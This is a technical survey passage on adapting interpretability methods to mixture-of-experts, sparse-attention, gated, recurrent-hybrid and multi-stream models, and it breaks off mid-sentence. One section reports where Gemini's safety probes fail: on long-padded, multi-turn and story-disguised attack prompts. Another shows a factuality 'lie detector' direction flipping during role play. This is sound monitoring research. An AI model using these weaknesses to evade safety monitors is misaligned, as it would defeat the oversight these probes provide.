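Researchers have used probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which all read the residual stream, on mixture-of-experts models with little change to the methods. Crosscoders also seem to work for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) used them to compare three open expert models before and after training on personalisation data, then moved the original models towards the personalised behaviour by boosting the experts associated with the new features. Attention heads have the same form in dense and mixture-of-experts models, so induction heads should also carry over, but none of these studies looked for them and this has not yet been established.

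Patching, ablation and causal tracing need the correction described above, with routing held fixed in one run and free in another. That correction is not enough for attribution patching, because its errors come from jumps that derivatives do not capture. A transcoder for a whole expert layer would have a related problem, since it would have to approximate a function with jumps. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 35 billion parameters. Herbst and colleagues could not test DeepSeek-V3 because it did not fit into memory, but they expect their results to hold for it because its routing is similarly sparse.

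The router gives researchers a place to intervene that dense models lack. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes two ways to do this without changing any weights. One adds a modest amount to an expert's router score. The other sets the score to the highest or lowest in the layer, which forces the expert to run or prevents it from running. In the small model that Ternovtsii and Bilak trained, pushing the router towards an expert for words about time raised the probability of such words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. Blocking one expert for place names cut their probability by 23%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But blocking an expert for numbers also had no effect, because the router seldom chose it on the test prompts.

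## Long inputs and restricted attention

Mixture-of-experts designs leave attention unchanged, but leading models have altered it too, mainly because their inputs have become much longer. Under full attention, a head makes about T²/2 comparisons on an input of T tokens. Increasing the input from the 512 tokens of the induction-head study to the million that some models now accept multiplies that number by about 3.8 million. Developers have therefore restricted which positions each position can attend to, or compressed the information it receives from them.

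Models often combine longer inputs with redesigned attention, but the two changes cause different problems. Longer inputs strain tools that researchers built on short text, even when the model uses full attention. Redesigned attention can change what an attention pattern means.

### Probes on million-token prompts

Google DeepMind wanted to detect when users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks without using much extra compute. A probe suits this because the model already computes the activations, so only the tiny classifier adds computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from a middle layer. They used no long prompts in training, and the single-message attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. They then tested the probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, which they made by padding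 coding requests and harmful requests with public code repositories on related subjects. The harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

The simplest probe gives each token a score w·xⱼ, where xⱼ is the activation at position j, and averages the scores over all n tokens:

f = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

The probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones because it averages scores over the whole prompt. As a made-up example, suppose a harmful request is 50 tokens long, each of its tokens scores 8, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is (400 − 150)/200 = 1.25, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the harmful tokens still score 8, but the average is −0.9995, so the probe misses them.

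An *attention probe* uses a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations:

f = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation after a small network has transformed it, and q and v are learned vectors. The full probe adds up several such heads. Suppose q·y is 6 for harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, so that each harmful token gets e⁶ ≈ 403 times the weight of a harmless one. In the short prompt, the 50 harmful tokens receive 99% of the weight and the score is 7.9. In the long prompt, they receive 2.2% and the score falls to −0.8. The probe would need a q·y of about 7.7 to catch the long attack, but it already classifies the short prompts correctly at 6, so training does little to raise it. The real attention probe missed 88% of long attacks.

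Kramár and colleagues' first redesign, *MultiMax*, replaces the average with a maximum. Each head uses only its highest-scoring token, so in the example the score stays at 8 however long the prompt is. But a maximum also makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.02% for a prompt of 200 harmless tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads detected every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

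The design they selected is a compromise that takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and reports the highest average. A stray high score is usually diluted by its nine neighbours, while a harmful request of 50 tokens fills many windows completely. They also searched for other designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests a program. It produced variations on MultiMax without being given the idea.

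| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
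| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Training the probes on long prompts works, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for a set of million-token prompts do not fit in the memory of the accelerator chips, so training required building a pipeline to move them in and out. The redesigned probes perform nearly as well without being trained on long prompts. Small differences between these probes mean little. Nearly all the miss rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of 231 prompts. If so, the gap between 3.03% and 4.76% is four prompts.

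Probes carry over to long inputs better than the 99% suggests. Scores that a probe learned on short prompts still pick out harmful text inside a million tokens of code, but the formula for combining them failed. Kramár and colleagues' findings informed probes that Google has since deployed on live Gemini traffic. Other changes in the input remain harder to handle than length. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several messages, and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

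The same arithmetic applies to a model's own attention heads. If one relevant token outscores all the others by 6, it gets 44% of a head's attention among 512 tokens but only 0.04% among a million. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows, in a simplified model, that attention stays selective if the scores grow in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. In the example, this scaling would raise the relevant token's share among a million tokens to 37%. Alibaba's Qwen models use a correction of this kind. A head's attention pattern on a short prompt is therefore a poor guide to its pattern on a long one unless the researcher knows whether and how the model rescales its scores.

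### Directions that flip during a conversation

The redesigned probes still rely on a direction meaning the same thing wherever it occurs. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found cases where the meaning changes. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. To find a "factuality" direction, they gave the model yes/no questions with each possible answer already filled in, and trained a logistic regression on the residual stream at the answer token to separate true answers from false ones.

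The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. After three short exchanges, false answers to basic science questions scored as more factual than true ones. Perhaps the direction had only tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. So they added opposite-day prompts to the training data and obtained a direction that separated true answers from false ones with or without the instruction.

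Even this more robust direction reversed during longer role plays. In one, the AI goes from describing the spiritual power of chakras to declaring itself a god. The researchers replayed this script to Gemma, which had not written it, and asked questions along the way. The factuality scores reversed on questions about chakras but stayed roughly the same on general science questions. The model's accuracy also fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. When the researchers had the model play both sides of an argument about machine consciousness, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

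That last result suggests that the direction tracks what the current character would assert. Training on opposite-day prompts rules out the simplest version of this explanation, but not a version in which the model plays a character who sincerely believes what it says. If the explanation is correct, the model may not have lost track of the facts, and the label "factuality" is wrong. Either way, a lie detector calibrated on isolated questions can give the wrong answer in the middle of a conversation. In some conversations, adding the same steering vector at different points also pushed the model's behaviour in opposite directions.

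Length alone does not seem to be the cause. Opposite day needed only three exchanges, whereas a science-fiction story with a requested length of ten pages changed the scores very little. Long conversations just give a model more time to settle into a role. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so larger models may be more susceptible. The evidence covers few conversations, and Lampinen and colleagues could repeat only the opposite-day result in a second model family, Qwen3. Still, it counts against the common assumption that a sparse autoencoder feature keeps one meaning throughout a text.

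### The cost of inspecting long inputs

Some methods become impractical on long inputs, whether or not they remain valid. An attention head's pattern is a table of weights with one row and one column per token. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) points out that at 100,000 tokens this table holds ten billion weights, or 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers of 8 heads, so storing every pattern would take about 5.4 terabytes. At a million tokens, a single head would need 2 terabytes. Running the model does not require this storage, because modern software computes the table in blocks and discards them, but a researcher who wants to look at the pattern has to keep it.

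Rosser and colleagues avoid computing the whole table by searching for its important parts. Their algorithm groups tokens into blocks, of 32 tokens for example, and uses repeated halving to narrow down which earlier blocks matter most to each block. Its running time grows as T log T and its memory in proportion to T. The algorithm then looks for the smallest number of blocks that still lets the model produce the same next two tokens. On reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, this discarded 97 to 99% of the links. On a task that required finding one sentence in a long text, it discarded 90 to 96%, and the route from the sentence to the answer remained visible.

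Matching two tokens is a lenient standard, because much of what a model does may not show up in its next two tokens. Beyond 8,000 tokens, the pruning also made the model worse at finding sentences near the end of the text. The method makes long inputs searchable, but it reduces an attention pattern to a map of which passages interact.

Attribution graphs, such as those in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, grow just as fast. Each node is one feature at one layer and one token position, as *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains, so the number of nodes grows with the length of the input and the number of possible connections grows with the square of that length. For example, if a model has 30 layers and 50 active features per layer at each position, the graph for a 100-token prompt has 150,000 nodes and about 11 billion possible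 pairs. The graph for a 100,000-token prompt has 150 million nodes and about a million times as many pairs.

Researchers cope by limiting prompt length and the number of features. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, skipped prompts longer than 550 characters and kept at most 8,192 features. That many features would come to about one for every twelve tokens in a 100,000-token input. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a single graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100 chip, even with a limit of 7,500 features.

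These graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, which leaves out a large part of what happens in a long input, where much of the model's task is finding the right passage. Anthropic researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they tried to train an interpretable substitute for attention layers, but had trouble scaling it to large numbers of heads and turned to simpler experiments. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains the model itself to use fewer attention connections. After further training on long texts, a model with about 0.4% of these connections active found hidden sentences 92% of the time, as did the ordinary model. The paper still calls interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

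### Three ways to restrict attention

**Sliding windows.** In a sliding-window layer, each position attends only to the last w tokens. Google's Gemma 3 (2025) combines these layers with *global* layers, which attend to all earlier tokens. A windowed head's attention pattern is smaller than a global head's and just as readable. But information can travel further than the window, because each layer can copy it onward from where the previous layer left it. *InAttention* (2024) gives the effective reach as the window length times the number of layers. With a window of 1,000 tokens, a fact 5,000 tokens back can arrive in five hops, and no single head's pattern shows the whole path. Induction heads that copy over long distances in one step must be in the global layers.

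**Latent attention.** Here the model compresses what it stores about each token. In standard attention it keeps a separate key and value for every head. In latent attention a layer first computes one short vector c for each position, and every head derives its key and value from it. Leaving out a normalisation step,

c = W_D x,  k_h = W_K^h c,  v_h = W_V^h c

where x is the layer's input and h is the head. A separate small key carries the token's position. The model needs to keep only c and the positional key. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) use this design, and so do some layers of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (2026).

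Each token still has its own entry and each head its own weights over tokens, so the attention pattern stays readable. Researchers may even learn more from it than before, because each score is the sum of a content part and a position part, which they can examine separately. However, the heads in a layer are less independent, because patching c at one position changes the keys and values there together, for every head in that layer.

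**Learned selection.** The most disruptive change lets the model select which tokens to read. In DeepSeek's sparse attention, introduced in 2025, a small component called an *indexer* scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only the k with the highest scores. This kind of selection has quickly become popular. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025) counts over 150 papers from the year to January 2026 with "sparse attention" in the title.

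DeepSeek-V4 also compresses the text it attends to. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that some layers merge every m tokens into one entry and then select among the entries, while others compress much more heavily. The layers that select also keep a small sliding window of recent uncompressed tokens. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 layers select the top 512 entries and 20 layers read a version of the text compressed 128 to 1.

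This makes a head's pattern harder to interpret in two ways. First, a weight of zero used to mean that the token was irrelevant to the head. Now it may mean that the indexer never selected the token, so a researcher has to inspect the indexer as well. Second, a weight on a compressed entry can't be attributed to any one token. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026), an engineering paper, reports the same difficulty, that the stored history is no longer a set of independent entries, one per token. This matters a great deal for an induction head, which has to find the token that came right after an earlier match. If 128 tokens share an entry, a strong weight on that entry shows only the approximate position from which the head is copying.

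Selection causes the same problem as routers in mixture-of-experts models, since a patch in an early layer can change which entries the indexer selects and make the output jump. A second run with the selection held fixed should work here too. The jumps may be smaller than with routers, because entries near the cut-off probably receive little attention.

Restricted attention does reduce the storage needed for attention weights. At a million tokens, a head that reads 512 entries per position produces about a gigabyte of weights, instead of two terabytes for a head that reads every entry.

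### Retrieval heads and induction heads in newer models

In 2024 Wu and colleagues identified *retrieval heads*, which fetch information from far back in the input. The researchers hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long text and asked the model about it. A head scored highly if the token it attended to most was in the needle and matched the token the model was writing. These heads resemble induction heads that work over long distances. Wu and colleagues reported that retrieval heads are few, that they form mostly during pretraining, and that some are active only in certain contexts.

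*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses this finding to convert a model with full attention into a sparse one, in which retrieval heads keep access to the whole text and the other heads drop distant tokens.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, tested the three properties in six newer models that read both text and images, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. In Gemma 3 they searched only the global layers, because the windows of the other heads don't reach far enough back. They scored each head by the attention from the question's words to the evidence, minus the attention to the evidence when the question was just "N/A". Between 4.4% and 10.2% of heads accounted for half of the total score. Of the 58 top text-retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were also top heads in the text-only Qwen3-8B, compared with about three expected by chance. Retrieval heads are therefore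 one of the clearer cases of findings carrying over from one model to another, at least within a model family.

Retrieval heads are less stable across input lengths. When Li and colleagues compared the top text-retrieval heads at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, 71% were the same. Rosser and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate on a few passages and also found different ones at different lengths. The heads that Li and colleagues found on short inputs still mattered on long ones, however. Switching them off in Qwen3-VL-8B cut text-retrieval accuracy at 100,000 tokens and above to 9.1%. Switching off the 5% of heads they had found at 128,000 tokens lowered the score on questions about long documents from 48.2% to 5.7%, while switching off 5% at random lowered it to 32.2%.

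Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's output at all, as Barez and colleagues recount. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, show that for retrieval the weights can point to the wrong heads. Their questions require an inference. The text might mention that Yuki lives near the Eiffel Tower, for instance, and the question might ask who has been to a certain place without using any of the same words. A useful head may then attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write something that favours "Yuki", so a test that looks for literal copying will miss it. They scored heads by what they write:

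φ = α · (u · W_O v)

where α is the attention weight on a token, v the token's value vector, W_O the matrix that writes the head's output to the residual stream, and u the output layer's direction for the right answer. A head's final score is φ summed over the needle, minus the average contribution from an equally long stretch of other text. In an illustration they give, a head with a weight of 0.30 contributes nothing to the answer, while a head with a weight of 0.08 contributes 1.3.

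On Qwen3-8B, switching off the top 50 heads by this measure reduced the answer score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to 0. Switching off the top 50 by the 2024 measure reduced it only to 0.292. Recall of facts from training and simple arithmetic stayed normal, so the heads are specific to retrieval. In most of the six models that Gema and colleagues tested, looking at what heads write worked at least as well as looking only at their attention, but in Gemma 3 27B attention alone did better once they removed 20 or more heads. The individual heads are also harder to identify than the group. On Qwen3-8B, a ranking by activation patching had only two of its top ten heads in common with the ranking by this measure. The texts were at most 5,000 tokens long, so the results are more informative about the definition of a retrieval head than about very long inputs.

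Neither study includes a model with latent attention, but there is a small test for induction heads in one. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a latent-attention model with 114 million parameters and classified its 192 heads. They found heads that attend to the previous token, mostly in early layers, and five induction heads, all in layer 12. That fits the two-step mechanism known from standard attention.

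S and colleagues suggest that the induction heads share a layer because they share the vector c. This is much less certain than the existence of the heads, because they compared their model with published results on other models rather than training a matching model with standard attention. The five heads also put only 19 to 25% of their attention on the right tokens, in 64-token passages from simple stories. Their probes did support the idea that c carries content more than position. At layer 12, a probe on c scored 95.5% at telling whether a token was a character in the story, the same as a probe on the full residual stream. It scored 22% at telling which of 16 ranges the token's position fell in. S and colleagues call this near chance, but chance is about 6%, so c does carry some information about position.

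### Attention sinks

Many heads in ordinary transformers put much of their attention on the first token, even though it often carries no meaning. Researchers call this token an *attention sink*. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. If it goes to a token with a very small value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream and is effectively off. Anyone who takes the attention pattern at face value will mistake this inactive head for one that is using information from the first token.

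Sinks became a practical problem when engineers used sliding windows on models trained without them. Once the first few tokens dropped out of view, the models' predictions collapsed, and keeping just four of those tokens restored them. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, recount this history along with the most widely cited remedy, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). The remedy multiplies a head's output by a learned *gate* between 0 and 1:

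output = g(x) ⊙ Σ αⱼ vⱼ

where g depends on the current position's activation x and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A head can now switch itself off by closing the gate. In a 15-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. It also shrank *massive activations*, a few entries in the residual stream that are far larger than all the others, from about 1,053 to 94.

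Massive activations and attention sinks are separable. When Qiu and colleagues gated only the value vectors, the massive activations shrank but some of the sink remained. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that gates computed from the current activation removed sinks entirely, while fixed gates, and gates that depended only on the token or its position, did not. Whether a head has anything to retrieve changes from one point in the text to the next, and without a gate that can respond to this, the head uses the sink instead.

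Results from small models are mixed. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gating reduced sinks in a model with 410 million parameters. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), a model with 124 million parameters kept its sink under two kinds of gate but lost it when the researchers added an empty "phantom" slot that heads could attend to. Those gates seem to act on the value vectors, which would fit Qiu and colleagues' result. Rizwan and colleagues gated the output itself in a model of about a million parameters and still could not reproduce the published effect, although changing the training objective removed almost all of the sink. Models that small may not be a good guide to what gating does in large ones.

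Gating removes one source of misleading attention patterns but introduces another. A gated head no longer needs to put heavy attention on the first token, so its pattern should show more clearly which tokens it selects for. But the head may put 90% of its attention on a relevant name and still contribute almost nothing because its gate is at 0.02, so researchers have to read the gate along with the pattern. Rizwan and colleagues count 24 layers out of 93 in Kimi K3 that combine a gate with latent attention; the other 69 use a recurrence instead of standard attention.

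## Recurrent layers and multiple residual streams

Kimi K3 has 69 recurrent layers, which keep no separate record of each earlier token and so have no attention pattern to read. They also lack the attention heads in which researchers found circuits such as the one for identifying indirect objects. DeepSeek's newest models keep attention but split the residual stream into several parallel streams, so they lack the single running vector that the logit lens and steering need.

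### How a recurrent layer works

A recurrent layer reads tokens in order and keeps a *state*, an array of numbers that stays the same size however long the text gets. At each token it updates the state and computes an output from it. Mamba, a design from 2023, does this separately for each channel of the layer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, write the update as

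hₜ = Aₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ + D xₜ

where xₜ is the channel's input at token t, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. The entries of Aₜ lie between 0 and 1 and set how fast old content fades. Bₜ sets what the layer writes to the state and Cₜ what it reads from it. All three depend on the input, so the layer can hold on to a name and ignore a comma. Before the recurrence, a short *convolution* mixes each token with the few before it. The layer adds its result to the residual stream, just as an attention layer would. RWKV, another 2023 design, alternates recurrent blocks with blocks that resemble feed-forward layers.

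Mamba-2, the 2024 successor, has a simpler decay, a single number aₜ. If the recurrence is unrolled, as Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, do, the part of the output that comes from the state is

yₜ = Σ (aₛ₊₁ ⋯ aₜ)(Cₜ · Bₛ) xₛ

summed over all tokens s up to t. This closely resembles attention, with Cₜ as the query, Bₛ as the key and xₛ as the value. A researcher can even compute a weight for each earlier token, although these weights may be negative and need not sum to one.

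Unlike attention, the recurrence has no step that sharpens the weights. Suppose a layer has stored "wood" under the key (1, 0) and "steel" under the key (0.6, 0.8), with no decay. The query (1, 0) returns "wood" plus 0.6 times "steel". An attention head that multiplies the same two scores by 10 before applying a softmax gives "wood" 98% of the weight. The interference gets worse as more items share the state. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) cites a proof that the length of text from which a recurrent model can reliably retrieve grows at most in proportion to the size of its state. It also finds that Mamba can fail to pick out the right item even when the question comes first, which leaves it little to store, so limited capacity isn't the only problem.

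Developers therefore build *hybrids*, which keep a few attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has one attention layer for every three recurrent layers, and IBM's Granite-4.0-H models have 4 attention layers out of 40. In Nvidia's Nemotron-H, 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention.

### Three early tests on small models

In 2024, three groups tested whether methods and findings from transformers carry over to purely recurrent models. The largest of these models had 7 billion parameters, and the two used for circuit analysis had fewer than 400 million.

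*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. It first tested steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a survival instinct. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, and several behaviours hardly changed in either. RWKV 7B responded less than the transformer Llama 2 7B, but more consistently across layers. Steering also worked on the recurrent state. Adding a "French minus English" vector to RWKV's state once, just before its reply, made it tell its story in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, presumably because a change to the stream already alters the state.

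Their second test used the *tuned lens*, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer:

logitsₗ = W_U(Mₗhₗ + bₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream at layer l, and training adjusts Mₗ and bₗ until the layer's prediction resembles the model's final one. In both recurrent designs, the tuned lens predicted text better than the plain logit lens, and it improved steadily with depth, as in transformers. The logit lens did badly in Mamba's early layers, where it mostly returned the input tokens. This is because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, as some transformers do, not because it is recurrent.

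For the third test, Paulo and colleagues trained both models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes for the correct answer on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" and tested them on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". Across eleven tasks, logistic regression probes scored an average of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one task, they did no better than chance in either model.

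Probes, steering and the tuned lens all work on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV still have, so it is not very surprising that these methods also work on those models. Circuits are a harder test of whether findings about transformers carry over, because the known circuits consist largely of attention heads.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for the indirect-object circuit in a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters. Each prompt had three names. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, and the model should name Lucas. They patched each layer's input at each position and found that layers 0 and 39 mattered most. They also replaced what every layer received from earlier tokens with data from an altered prompt, then restored the layers one at a time until accuracy returned to about 90%. Every set of restored layers included layers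 15 and 39, but only 18% included layer 0.

In layer 39, the convolution shifts each name one position forward before the recurrence stores it. For each name, the researchers averaged the input to the recurrence at that shifted position. When they subtracted one name's average and added another's, the model preferred the new name more than 95% of the time. The swap worked between any of the first three names but much less well between a name's first and second mention, so an earlier layer must already have marked the repetition.

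This is a partial circuit, much less complete than the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not work out what happens before layer 39 or how later layers decode the answer. But activation patching worked, and so did automated circuit searches based on it.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared the features of Pythia-160M, a transformer, with those of Mamba-130M, which was trained on the same text. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they searched all the Mamba features for the one whose activations correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. They also included a control that most studies of a change in architecture or training lack, repeating the search with a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original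 Pythia.

| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia with another seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, new autoencoders | 0.81 |

On this measure, changing the architecture lowers the score by only 0.02 more than changing the seed does. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no match between Pythia and Mamba. The 0.02 difference slightly understates the effect of changing the architecture, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so there were twice as many candidates for each match. The best matches are also mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. More complex features usually correlated at between 0.3 and 0.8. But simple features also raise the score for the second Pythia, so they can't explain why the two scores are so close.

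The researchers then traced induction in Mamba. Transformers do this with two attention heads in different layers, but Mamba relies mostly on a single layer, the 17th. Its convolution combines a token A with the B that follows it, and its state stores the pair until A appears again. The layer writes the pair one position after B. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found a similar delay with names, and neither group could explain it.

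### Where hybrids retrieve information

Hybrid models have both recurrent and attention layers, so either kind could retrieve a fact given earlier in the prompt. Kale and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of which kind does. Michalak and Abreu found that hybrids can't retrieve once their attention heads are switched off, and that the recurrent layers don't compensate. Bick and colleagues traced a key step of retrieval to the attention layers. Neither study shows what the recurrent layers contribute.

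Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave models a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. When they cut Qwen3.5-9B off after a given layer, it guessed at random unless the remaining layers included attention layer 19, which they call the *reader*. They then replaced the output of the three recurrent layers just before the reader, at the last token, with the output from a prompt that asked about another key. In 99% of cases the model then answered the other question. Replacing the output of any other block of recurrent layers had no effect.

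Replacing the output of just one of those three layers also never changed the answer, so a researcher who patched one layer at a time, as is common, would have missed the most important recurrent layers for this task. Removing all three would have been misleading too, because the model still answered every question correctly. The reader's attention to the right entry fell from 83% to 6%, but later attention layers took over, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

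The recurrent block supplies the reader's query. When Zeng and colleagues recomputed the reader's attention with a query from a run without the block, the reader selected the right entry on only about half the prompts. When they used the keys from a run without the block instead, it selected the right entry every time. The information is in the block's recurrent state. Replacing that state just before the last token redirected 99% of answers, while replacing the block's input at the last token redirected none.

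They also moved the Qwen block into a 7-billion-parameter Granite model in place of its two corresponding blocks, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations. Granite's accuracy was 94% with the Qwen block, compared with 0% without the blocks and 14% with a linear map alone. The two model families seem to have learned much the same computation, even though their recurrences differ (Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite uses Mamba-2). The reverse swap barely worked, with 46% accuracy compared with 35% when the block was removed and 75% when it was left in place.

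In two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, replacing a single block was not enough to redirect the answer, because several blocks guide different readers. Zeng and colleagues had to replace these blocks together, which redirected 98% of answers in the first model and 75% in the second.

Kale and colleagues studied a two-step task in twelve models, including both hybrids and ordinary transformers. To locate a ball, the model has to combine "the ball belongs to Alice" with "Alice is in the garden". The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from one story into a second story and measured which location became more likely. They designed the stories so that the result would depend on what the copied vector held. A vector holding "Alice" should favor Alice's location in the second story, one holding the finished answer should favor her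 location in the first story, and one holding only the position of the relevant sentence should favor a third location.

In all twelve models, the "Alice" effect peaked just before a layer with attention and fell across it, while the finished-answer effect rose. This is not very informative for models with attention in every layer, but in Nemotron-H the four attention layers accounted for 95% of the rise. Hybrids may even be easier to study in this respect, because in those that alternate the two kinds of layer, the step spans the equivalent of about two attention layers, compared with three to eight in models with attention in every layer.

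In every model, a probe could still read "Alice" from the residual stream after that step, even where copying the vector no longer moved the answer towards Alice's place. Anyone relying on the probe would have concluded that the model was still using the name.

In some hybrids, recurrent layers also do part of the retrieval. The hybrids that Kale and colleagues studied have between two and eight recurrent layers after the last attention layer. They replaced the states of these layers with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of the swapped place by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, but it rarely changed the model's first choice. Architecture doesn't predict which hybrids show this effect. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 does, but the 12-billion-parameter model from which Nvidia pruned it does not, so a finding about one hybrid may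 not hold even for a closely related model.

Both studies used artificial lists of facts. They agree that recurrent layers prepare the question and attention layers mostly look up the answer, but neither shows that this division holds in ordinary prose.

### Several residual streams in one model

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, replace the residual stream with n parallel streams. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, a paper from DeepSeek, write the update as

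Xₗ₊₁ = H_res Xₗ + H_postᵀ F(H_pre Xₗ)

where Xₗ has n rows, one for each stream, and F is an attention or feed-forward layer. The model uses three small matrices at every layer:

- H_pre (1 × n) blends the streams into the single vector that the layer reads.
- H_post (1 × n) sets how much of the layer's output goes to each stream.
- H_res (n × n) mixes the streams with one another.

When there is only one stream and every matrix entry is 1, this is the ordinary residual update. The model computes part of each matrix from its current activations, so the mixing varies from token to token. The design widens the residual stream without widening the layers. Xie and colleagues found that mixing the streams accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 total reduction in loss.

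Unrestricted mixing makes large models unstable, because a signal passes through the product of many mixing matrices. In a model with 27 billion parameters, that product amplified signals by a factor of up to about 3,000, and the loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps. *Manifold-constrained hyper-connections*, or mHC, prevent this by requiring H_res to be *doubly stochastic*: no entry is negative, and every row and column sums to one. An example is

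H_res = [0.9 0.1; 0.1 0.9]

Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't make the signal grow. Multiplying two of these mixing matrices gives another of the same kind, so this holds at any depth. With four streams, the design adds 6.7% to training time.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are the released large models that clearly use multiple residual streams. DeepSeek's model card (2026) dates both to 24 April 2026, and Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, says they have four streams. These models also have mixture-of-experts layers and learned selection in attention, so a single patch can change which experts run, which parts of the text the model attends to and how it mixes its streams.

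### Which stream to read and which to patch

When a model has several residual streams, the logit lens may not give a single intermediate prediction, because the result can depend on which stream or combination of streams the researcher reads. Suppose the logit lens puts "Paris" 4 logits above "Rome" in one stream and 3 logits below it in another. Averaging the two streams puts "Paris" ahead by 0.5. But if the next layer reads them with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the vector it receives puts "Rome" ahead by 1.6.

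The constraint on H_res offers a partial way out. Because its columns sum to one, mixing leaves the average of the streams unchanged. The average, x̄, therefore follows

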